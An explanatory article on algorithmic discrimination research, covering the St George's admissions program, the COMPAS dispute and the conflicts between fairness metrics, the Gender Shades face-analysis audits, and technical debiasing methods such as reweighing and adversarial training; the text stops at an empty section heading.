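# Algorithmic bias research: from technical debiasing to structural explanations, and what AI safety and governance took from it

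## Algorithmic discrimination and the field that grew up to study it

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system produces or sustains unjustified worse treatment or outcomes for a social group. The system may be a short list of scoring rules or a large machine-learning model, and the decision may concern a job interview, a loan or a prisoner's release. The computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists who study the problem disagree about its cause. Some blame flaws in the model, which engineers can measure and correct, while others blame what an organisation chose to predict, how its staff use the prediction, and the inequality surrounding both. The disagreement now matters outside the field because AI companies, government institutes and legislators have to decide which kinds of harm their rules cover.

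### The St George's admissions program

An early and unusually well-documented case comes from London. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School and one of its admissions assessors, set out to automate the first reading of applications. Most of the selection happened at that stage, since the school rejected about three-quarters of applicants on paper and made offers to about 70 per cent of those it interviewed. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote a program to imitate them, and in 1979 ran it alongside the human assessors. Its gradings matched theirs 90 to 95 per cent of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

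The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and sorted people into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". It used that label and the applicant's sex in calculating a score that decided who got an interview, with higher scores being worse. A non-European name could add 15 points, and being a woman added 3 on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by chance in November 1986. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that he passed an open office door, went in, and asked the administrator at the screen to enter one applicant as a white man. The score was 19. When the same applicant was entered as a non-white woman, it was 37, a difference equal to the two penalties combined. The man would have been given an interview and the woman rejected.

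Several people at the school already knew about the weights for name and birthplace. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and found nothing wrong. When staff later questioned the weights, Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions and made only a marginal difference. William Evans, the administrator who used the program, had complained in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law.

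The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister confirmed in Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, stressed that the program reflected bias already in the system and introduced none of its own. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European-sounding names, against 5 per cent at Westminster, which raised the question of what the other schools were doing. According to IEEE Spectrum, the Commission caught St George's only because the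 school had written its bias into code.

### Terms from law and from statistics

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from US law. A protected group shares a trait on which the law restricts discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of such a trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that burdens a protected group without adequate justification. In these terms, St George's practised disparate treatment because its program took race and sex as inputs. If Franglen had left both out and given points for attending a fee-paying school instead, the dispute would have been about disparate impact.

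Inputs as blatant as Franglen's are now unusual. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a *California Law Review* article, observes that developers usually exclude race when they build a model, in keeping with American equality law's commitment to formal colour-blindness. Modern disputes are therefore mostly about disparate impact and about proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something a system cannot observe directly. For example, a postcode can act as a proxy for race even if nobody intends it to.

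"Bias" has two meanings. In statistics, an estimate θ̂ of a true value θ is biased when its errors do not average out to zero. The bias is E[θ̂] − θ, the average estimate minus the true value. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy for everybody is statistically biased but does not discriminate against anyone. Social bias is a systematic and unfair disadvantage to a group, and it can persist in a system with very little statistical error. If θ is the grade that the St George's panel would have given, the program estimated θ well, but the panel's grades were themselves unfair. Franglen tested his program only against the panel's grades, and it succeeded on that test.

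### Where bias comes from: the 1996 account

Researchers had terms for algorithmic discrimination well before machine learning became common in hiring or policing. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman, who studied how values enter technical design, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called a computer system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. They then classified bias by its origin.

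Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes. One example in "Bias in Computer Systems" is a program that automated decisions under the British Nationality Act of 1981. The Act recognized a woman as the mother of all her children but a man as the father of only his legitimate ones, and the program encoded that rule accurately. The bias came from the statute, but the software could keep applying it after Parliament changed the law.

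Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or from the way designers work around them. Suppose a database matches organ donors with patients, and more patients qualify than fit on one screen. Patients on the first screen are more likely to be chosen than those on later screens, even though nobody intended to favor them.

Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind. For example, a cash machine that relies on written instructions may work well until a bank installs it in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read.

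St George's is clearly a case of preexisting bias, so a social explanation of algorithmic discrimination was in print long before the 2010s, when much of the field's effort went into debiasing. Debiasing means changing a model's data, training or outputs to improve its score on a fairness metric (a formula that compares decisions or errors across groups). Friedman and Nissenbaum also had predecessors. Abeba Birhane's history in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science begins with Joseph Weizenbaum, who developed an early computer system for the Bank of America in the 1950s and later argued that computerised banking let large institutions solidify existing hierarchies. Birhane then turns to the philosopher Langdon Winner, who in the 1970s and 1980s attacked the idea that technology is a neutral tool. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) starts in the seventeenth century.

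The older work also stayed in circulation. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016), a set of lecture slides from the height of the debiasing period, opens with the title of a 1995 essay by the communication scholar Oscar Gandy, "It's Discrimination, Stupid". Technical and social explanations were both present throughout, and the move from one to the other was a change of emphasis. Friedman and Nissenbaum wrote largely for designers, and wanted freedom from bias to be a criterion for a good system, alongside reliability and accuracy. Someone can believe that the cause is social and still look for a remedy in design, and much of the later dispute was about whether such a remedy is enough.

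### How data mining discriminates without intent

The most influential account of algorithmic discrimination in the 2010s came from Solon Barocas, a communication scholar by training, and Andrew Selbst, a lawyer and former electrical engineer. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), published in the *California Law Review* in 2016, argued that data mining can discriminate when nobody intends it to. Data mining means searching records for patterns that predict something of interest, such as which applicants will do well in a job. In July 2015 Barocas and Selbst took the argument to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The hiring examples in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) make the mechanisms easy to follow.

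Bias can enter before there is any data. An employer who wants "good" employees has to define "good" as something a computer can count, such as sales, months in the job, or a manager's rating. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each one may favour different applicants. The choice is unavoidable, and it determines much of what the model will later do.

The model then learns from examples, which may reflect past prejudice. If an employer has consistently turned away graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will learn to do the same. If managers have marked down disabled workers who performed as well as their colleagues, the model is trained on the low marks as if they were accurate. The sample can also underrepresent some groups. If the records include only a few older employees, and their strengths differ from those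 of the younger majority, the model will mostly learn to recognise the younger employees' strengths.

Coarse information also does harm, though less visibly. Employers rely on the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about skill, because it is free to look up and better information costs money. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities at lower rates, so a model that relies on university reputation will overlook capable people in those groups more often than in others.

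Proxies for protected traits are the hardest case. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was among its best predictors. Because American cities are racially segregated, this distance can also track race, so Evolv dropped it, though other companies kept it. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, uses the term "redundant encodings" for cases like this, where other variables already contain the information about the protected trait and deleting the trait itself removes little. No obvious rule determines how strongly a variable must correlate with a protected trait before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

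An employer could also deliberately exploit all this to hide a racial preference behind innocent-looking variables. Barocas and Selbst were less worried about this "masking", because intentional discrimination is already hard to prove and a prejudiced employer has little reason to go to the expense.

These mechanisms can make discrimination hard to challenge under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US ban on job discrimination. A disparate impact case under Title VII has three stages. The plaintiff first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer then responds that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Finally, the plaintiff may point to a less discriminatory alternative. A model that is "not good enough", because its data are skewed or its labels are prejudiced, can in theory fail at the employer's stage. But data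 mining is meant to find correlations with job performance, and a real correlation is much of what the employer needs to show, so a model that is "too good" at finding them probably passes.

The purely technical view has the most trouble with this accurate but unequal model. Its predictions may contain no error for an engineer to remove, because they reflect the uneven distribution of advantages among the applicants. Adjusting the results afterwards means deliberately favouring a group, and Barocas and Selbst expected that to encounter a long-standing disagreement in American law. On the anticlassification view, the law should stop anyone from sorting people by race or sex. On the antisubordination view, it should undo the lower standing of disadvantaged groups, which may require taking race or sex into account.

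Their argument is conceptual and legal. It identifies ways discrimination can arise but does not establish how often each occurs. They also saw benefits in the technology, telling the Commission that formal procedures can leave less room for individual prejudice and that tools which look past credentials had already helped some employers to diversify. They described much modern inequality as what sociologists call institutional discrimination, the product of entrenched routines and the lasting economic effects of past exclusion. The paper has a direct link to the work of 1996. A review in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work, placed it at the meeting point of two schools, one around Nissenbaum at New York University and the other around the computer scientist Ed Felten at Princeton. Barocas had earned a doctorate at New York University and then moved to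 Princeton.

### From a workshop to a conference

In December 2014 Barocas and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt held a workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML, alongside a large machine-learning conference in Montreal, and it became an annual event. The field gained public attention in 2016 through the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. In February 2018 a stand-alone conference called FAT* opened in New York, where Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented their finding that three commercial face-analysis products performed differently depending on a person's sex and skin tone. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, took on the conference in 2019, and it has been called FAccT since 2021. AI safety, the research community concerned with misalignment, dangerous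 misuse and loss of control in highly capable AI, developed largely separately from this field.

Self-criticism was part of the conference almost from the start. At the 2019 meeting, Selbst and co-authors warned that technical fixes go wrong when they abstract a model from its social setting. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, presented at the Seoul meeting in June 2022, examined the risks of collecting the data on race and sex that many fairness metrics require. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality had faced the opposite problem, a lack of data. It recommended a question about racial origin on the university application form because nobody could monitor admissions without one.

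In 2019, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale gave this change of emphasis its best-known label, the "second wave" of algorithmic accountability. First-wave researchers try to improve existing systems, while second-wave researchers ask whether anyone should use them at all and, if so, who should govern them. If a face recognition system fails on dark-skinned women, a first-wave researcher wants it to work equally well on everyone. A second-wave researcher asks whether the police should have it, since equal accuracy may only spread surveillance more evenly. Pasquale considered the two waves largely complementary but likely to clash later.

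The waves describe attitudes better than dates. Winner was asking second-wave questions in the 1970s, and Selbst has written work that belongs to each wave. Ochigame charged that formulas were displacing politics, describing a corporate-sponsored field aimed at redefining discrimination in algorithmic terms before regulation or in place of it. The first wave has a reply. Barocas argued that writing a goal down formally can force people to state the values behind it, which others can then dispute. The St George's case supports this to some extent, since the weights in the program were the evidence for the finding against the school.

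### Sociotechnical and structural accounts

Critics of the technical view offer two other explanations of harm. In the sociotechnical explanation, harm comes from the interaction between a model and the people, rules and organisations around it. In the structural explanation, it comes from lasting social arrangements that disadvantage a group even when no single person or model is at fault. Philosophers of structural injustice have developed this second idea in detail.

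The records from St George's partly support both the sociotechnical and the structural explanations. Staff treated the program as beyond question, a manager silenced a complaint, and the program's author could vouch for his own work. The Commission's remedies addressed these sociotechnical problems by calling for everyone involved in selection to find out what a program contains and for no one person to have sole charge of any stage. The low share of minority students at schools without such a program supports the structural explanation, as does a pattern later in medical careers. Lowry and Macpherson's editorial cites a study of doctors who had all passed the same higher examination in psychiatry by 1982. Two years later, four times as many overseas as British graduates were still in registrar posts, a training grade.

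If the sociotechnical account is complete, a better-run admissions office that understands its program well should end the harm. If the structural account is right, much of the harm will return by other routes, through schooling, money or the next selection committee. Technical repair can still help under either account. Deleting the penalties for race and sex from Franglen's program would have stopped its explicit discrimination at once, whereas handing the work back to the panel would have relied on the same people whose choices the program had copied.

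"Structural" also has a narrower technical use. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, applies it to any setting where relations among entities shape the outcome, such as links in a social network or positions in a ranking. A recommendation system that keeps directing attention to people who already have many connections is unfair in this sense. Whether it is also structurally unjust depends on who the poorly connected people are and why they have few connections.

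## How unfairness was measured, and why the measures conflict

The Commission for Racial Equality could read the weights in Franglen's program. Later investigators have rarely been able to do the same, either because a company keeps its model secret or because the model contains no list of penalties. Instead, they usually compare a system's results across groups, so they must decide which results should be equal. The 2016 dispute over COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending, showed that several reasonable answers conflict.

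### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe built COMPAS to turn 137 items from a questionnaire and criminal records, none of them about race, into a risk score from 1 to 10. In May 2016, *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, compared two people arrested for petty theft in Florida. COMPAS had rated Brisha Borden, a black teenager, as high risk and Vernon Prater, an older white man with a more serious record, as low risk. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse break-in.

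Two cases are too few to show a pattern, so the reporters also obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the scores to later criminal records, counting any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It then compared the results for black and white defendants.

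| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged as higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Rated low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Rated low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, ProPublica found that COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45 per cent) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 per cent) as higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, COMPAS had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk. Its mistakes therefore tended to count against black defendants and in favour of white ones.

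Northpointe looked at how many of the people COMPAS had flagged were rearrested. The figures were 63 per cent for black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants, so a flag predicted rearrest about equally well for both groups. The company said that unequal error rates naturally result from unbiased scoring when the groups' scores are distributed differently. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) also defended COMPAS and concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

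Both sets of percentages are correct. The two sides calculated them from the same table but divided by different totals. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway.

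ProPublica's data contain a mistake, but it does not change the main finding. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the reporters had correctly dropped people they could not follow for two years, but had wrongly kept those who had been rearrested. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data and raised the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36 to 45 per cent. The false positive rates of 45 and 23 per cent are unaffected, because they are calculated only from people who were not rearrested. The figures that Northpointe relied on are too high for both groups.

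### Four fairness metrics

Researchers have since given these comparisons names and formulas. Let A be a person's group, Y the outcome (1 if the person is rearrested, 0 if not), S the score, and Ŷ the prediction (1 if the score is high enough to flag the person). P(X | Z) means the probability of X among cases where Z is true.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the program to flag the same share of each group:

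P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

COMPAS flagged 59 per cent of black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants, so it fails a measure that requires equal flagging rates. A program that predicted every rearrest correctly would also fail, because the groups had different rearrest rates. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers the measure better suited to hiring or admissions and hard to justify for predicting crime.

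Equalized odds requires equal error rates among people with the same outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

When y = 0, the formula compares false positive rates, the shares of people without the outcome whom the program flags. When y = 1, it compares the shares of people with the outcome whom the program flags, which is equivalent to comparing false negative rates. ProPublica's complaint was that these error rates differed between groups. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed the metric later in 2016. In ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Srebro said that without it one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty".

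Predictive parity was Northpointe's defence. It requires a flag to be right equally often in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Calibration applies the same idea to every score separately:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s

A stricter version of calibration requires the score to be an accurate probability, so that 70 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.7 have the outcome. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If one group's flagged members mostly score 10 and another's mostly score 5, a flag will be right more often in the first group, even though people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome in both. Chouldechova found COMPAS approximately calibrated by race. It also satisfied predictive parity at the cut-off ProPublica used and at higher ones, but its error rates were unequal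 across the whole range of cut-offs.

### Why predictive parity and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova showed that this pattern was unavoidable, using an identity that connects four quantities within any group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the program fails to flag.
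- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags.

In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the program correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives, and dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

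FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend, and the program flags 300 of them. Since 60 per cent of its flags are correct, it must flag 500 people in total, including 200 of the 500 who will not reoffend, which gives a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In the second group, 300 people will reoffend, and the program flags 180 of them. It flags 300 people in total, including 120 of the 700 who will not reoffend, which gives a false positive rate of about 17 per cent. The program catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable, but people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group.

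The rearrest rates in Broward County were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Putting the black base rate into the identity, while keeping the PPV and FNR that COMPAS had for white defendants, raises the false positive rate from 23 to 38 per cent. The rest of the gap between the groups' false positive rates comes from differences in PPV and FNR. If predictive parity holds when base rates are unequal, at least one error rate must therefore differ between the groups, but the identity does not determine which one or by how much.

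Chouldechova also worked out how the gap in false positive rates could affect sentences. If a flag adds a fixed amount of time to a sentence, the average sentences of black and white defendants who will not reoffend differ by that time multiplied by the gap. If a flag added a year, the Broward figures imply that, among defendants who were never rearrested, black defendants would serve about eleven weeks more on average than white defendants.

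A designer can choose which equality to give up, and the consequences differ. To keep flags equally reliable for both groups while lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants, COMPAS would have to miss about 70 per cent of the black defendants who were later rearrested. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the reliability of flags differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. ProPublica reported that when she reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups, 69 per cent of flags on black defendants were correct, compared with 59 per cent of flags on white defendants. A flag would then be stronger evidence against a black defendant than against a white one, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat them differently.

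### The Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan theorem

The conflict does not depend on where anyone draws the line between high and low risk. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who receive a given score, the share with the outcome equals that score.
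- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

According to the theorem, risk scores can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates.

Calibrated scores can also meet the balance conditions only if the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. In each group, px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). If p differs between the groups, the same x and y satisfy both groups' equations only when x = 1 and y = 0.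 Everyone with the outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal, so settling for approximate fairness does little to resolve the conflict. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including a panel of human judges, so replacing the software with people would not resolve it either.

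A tool can meet these conditions without being good. If two groups have equal base rates, a program can satisfy all three by giving everyone the same score, which doesn't help a judge distinguish one defendant from another.

### Whether fairness requires any of these metrics

The conflict between metrics makes some unfairness inevitable only if fairness requires satisfying every one of them. Many readers concluded that some unfairness is inevitable, but philosophers have disputed whether fairness requires each metric. In 2018, the computer scientist Ben Green and the philosopher Lily Hu made the related objection that showing statistics to be incompatible does not show that fairness is impossible.

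Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested eleven proposed criteria against an example designed to contain no unfairness. Each person receives a weighted coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. A program predicts how each coin will land. It uses the number on the label as its score and predicts heads if that number is above 0.5. No other program could be expected to do better, and this one does not use the room assignments.

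In Hedden's example, room A has twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has ten with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly in line with their labels, each room has ten heads and ten tails, so the base rates are equal. But the program's false positive rate is 30 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, and its false negative rate is 10 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B. Its predictions of heads are correct 75 per cent of the time in A and 60 per cent in B. It also fails demographic parity, because it predicts heads for twelve people in A and ten in B. The program satisfies only one of the eleven criteria, calibration within groups.

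The error rates differ because the coins in room B are closer to even, which makes their flips harder to predict. An error rate reflects both how a program treats people and how predictable those people are, and it does not separate the two. Hedden concludes that calibration may be necessary for fairness but the other criteria are not. Violating one of those others can still be evidence that something is wrong, perhaps that the program relies on a proxy for group membership.

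Hedden concedes that rooms are unlike races, since nobody has been oppressed because of a room and a room does not influence a coin. His critics think these differences matter more than he allows. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023), which summarises a reply Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, distinguishes predictions based on one individual from predictions based on other people. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas Borden's score depended on how other people with similar answers had behaved, so she bore the consequences of their conduct. On this view, a metric that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for defendants.

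Even calibration is open to challenge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Hu argued in 2025 that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for every group its subjects belong to, unless it is perfectly accurate, so it is wrong to say that the score means the same thing whatever a person's group. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica estimated that 61 per cent of the men it rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48 per cent of the women.

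Calibrated scores can also treat people unfairly. In a talk abstract titled *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the statistician Sharad Goel warned that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable". For example, a bank could ignore applicants' own finances and give everyone in a neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average repayment rate. Its scores could be perfectly calibrated even if it turned away every reliable borrower in a poor area. Goel was just as critical of forcing error rates to be equal, which he said can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

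In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Hellman objects to the comparison itself. Predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about someone with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. She looks instead at the ratio of a group's false positive rate to its false negative rate. Choosing a cut-off involves deciding how much worse it is to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one, and that decision should not depend on race. In Broward County the ratio was about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference only as a reason for suspicion, since unequal base rates can also cause it. She would prefer to make the program more accurate, even if that requires using race to decide which other facts are informative. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better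 for white defendants than for black ones.

Whether a false positive rate is unfair depends largely on the harm a false positive does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a high rate looks unfair to black defendants if being flagged means prison, but not if it brings them helpful services. In *Fairness in Machine Learning: Against False Positive Rate Equality as a Measure of Fairness*, Robert Long argues that decision-makers should instead give equal weight to the risk and harm of mistakes for each group. This can mean using different cut-offs when the same mistake does more damage to one group.

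Hedden's example seems to show that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. It is a much weaker defense of a program like COMPAS, where the groups are not random and people dispute which facts a prediction should use. For such a program, a failed metric is best treated as a reason to investigate the cause. Other cases are easier to judge. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonable cost to others. The best-known test of commercial face analysis found products that fit this description.

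### Auditing products from outside

ProPublica could calculate error rates because it obtained the scores and arrest records under Florida's public-records laws. Companies rarely release such data, so researchers often test a product on examples whose correct answers they already know. Buolamwini and Gebru did this in *Gender Shades* (2018), a study of software that labels faces as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 80 and 86 per cent of two standard collections of test photographs, so a product could score well on either collection while often failing on darker faces.

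Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They classified skin tone on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale used by dermatologists and grouped the faces as lighter or darker. They submitted the portraits to products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii, and compared error rates for four subgroups.

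Microsoft's product misclassified 6.3 per cent of faces overall, but 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Checking sex and skin tone separately would also have understated the problem. Face++ misclassified 0.7 per cent of darker-skinned men, a slightly lower rate than for lighter-skinned men, but 34.5 per cent of darker-skinned women.

All three companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on these versions and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table gives error rates in per cent.

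| Product | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 0.3 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5 |

This difference suggests that public naming pushed the first three companies to improve, although five products are too few to rule out other explanations. The second audit also reused the first one's portraits, so it could not show whether the gains extended to ordinary photographs. Amazon disputed the findings about its product, according to a newspaper report that Hellman cites. Officials in Broward County, by contrast, told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used COMPAS.

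The face-analysis companies could narrow the gap without sacrificing another kind of fairness. A photo of a face contains most of the information needed to label it correctly, so their products can approach perfect prediction, which is one of the two exceptions to the impossibility theorem. Tools that predict arrests from a questionnaire can't, because the answers contain far too little information about who will be arrested in two years' time.

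### What error rates leave unmeasured

An error rate is only as reliable as the answers counted as correct. Buolamwini and Gebru had to label each politician male or female because the products recognised only those two categories, so their test could not measure how well the software performed on people who fit neither. In Broward County, the correct answer was whether a person was arrested, which is an imperfect measure of whether they committed a crime.

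Fairness measures are also less reliable for small samples, a problem that grows as auditors examine more specific groups. In a subgroup of 20 people, one extra mistake moves the error rate by five percentage points. Ferrara shows that standard metrics often report violations in small groups when the differences are mostly noise, while fixed thresholds miss real disparities in large groups. He proposes statistical tests that adapt to a group's size and identify when there is too little data to draw a conclusion.

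A model can also treat groups differently and still produce equal results. In a hiring model, one feature might raise women's scores while another lowers them, so that the two effects cancel out. To detect this, Ferrara and his co-authors calculate how much each feature contributed to each decision, then train a second model to predict a person's group from those contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently, even if it selects them at identical rates.

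An error rate measures how often a system is wrong, but not what happens to the person afterwards. The same mistaken label might lead to someone seeing an irrelevant advertisement or being stopped at a border. An error rate also does not settle the second-wave question of whether anyone should use the system at all.

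## How technical debiasing works and where it fails

When an audit finds a gap between groups, engineers can try to close it by changing the data a model learns from, the objective that guides its training, or the outputs it produces. These methods can usually shrink the gap they target, but they do much less to reduce bias that the chosen metric doesn't capture.

### Correcting the data

Suppose a company wants to train a hiring model on the records of 100 past applicants, 50 from each of two groups. It hired 30 people from group A and 10 from group B. A model that learns from these records will probably favour group A, even without the group label. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a remedy called reweighing, which gives some records more influence on the training than others. The weight of a record is the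 share of such records there would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual share:

W(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

Half the applicants belong to group A, and the company hired 40 per cent of all applicants. If hiring were unrelated to group, hired members of group A would make up 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent, of the records. They actually make up 30 per cent, so each of their records gets a weight of 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. Hired members of group B make up only 10 per cent, so each of their records gets a weight of 0.2/0.1, or 2.0.

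| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, hired | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Group A, rejected | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Group B, hired | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Group B, rejected | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

Both groups now have a weighted hiring rate of 40 per cent. The company needs the group labels to train the model but not to score new applicants.

Kamiran and Calders also describe a blunter method, "massaging", which changes the labels themselves. Here it would turn ten of group B's rejections into hires and ten of group A's hires into rejections, starting with the cases a preliminary model scores closest to the borderline.

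Reweighing makes the training records satisfy demographic parity, but a model trained on them may not. The model can give both groups the same average score and still put more of group A above the cut-off. Reweighing also treats the whole gap in hiring as unjustified, even if part of it reflects real differences in qualifications. It does not correct individual records either. If a prejudiced manager turned away a capable member of group B, the data still include that rejection, with slightly less weight.

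### Correcting the training objective

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. Constrained training looks for the smallest error among models that keep some gap below a limit γ, for example:

minimise error(f), subject to |FPR_a(f) − FPR_b(f)| ≤ γ

If γ is zero, the false positive rates must be equal, and a larger γ allows some difference. Many algorithms turn this constraint into a penalty and minimise the error plus λ times the amount by which the gap exceeds γ. If the resulting model still breaks the limit, the algorithm raises λ and trains again.

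Adversarial debiasing, which Brian Hu Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell proposed in 2018, replaces the fixed formula with a second model. The first model predicts the outcome, and the second, the adversary, learns to predict a person's group from the first model's prediction. The two train together, and the first is trained both to predict the outcome well and to make the adversary fail. If no adversary could beat chance, the predictions would contain no information about group, which amounts to demographic parity. To aim for equalized odds instead, the designer also gives the adversary the true outcome. How much the adversary's failure shows depends on how strong the adversary is, since a stronger one might still identify the group.

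### Correcting the outputs

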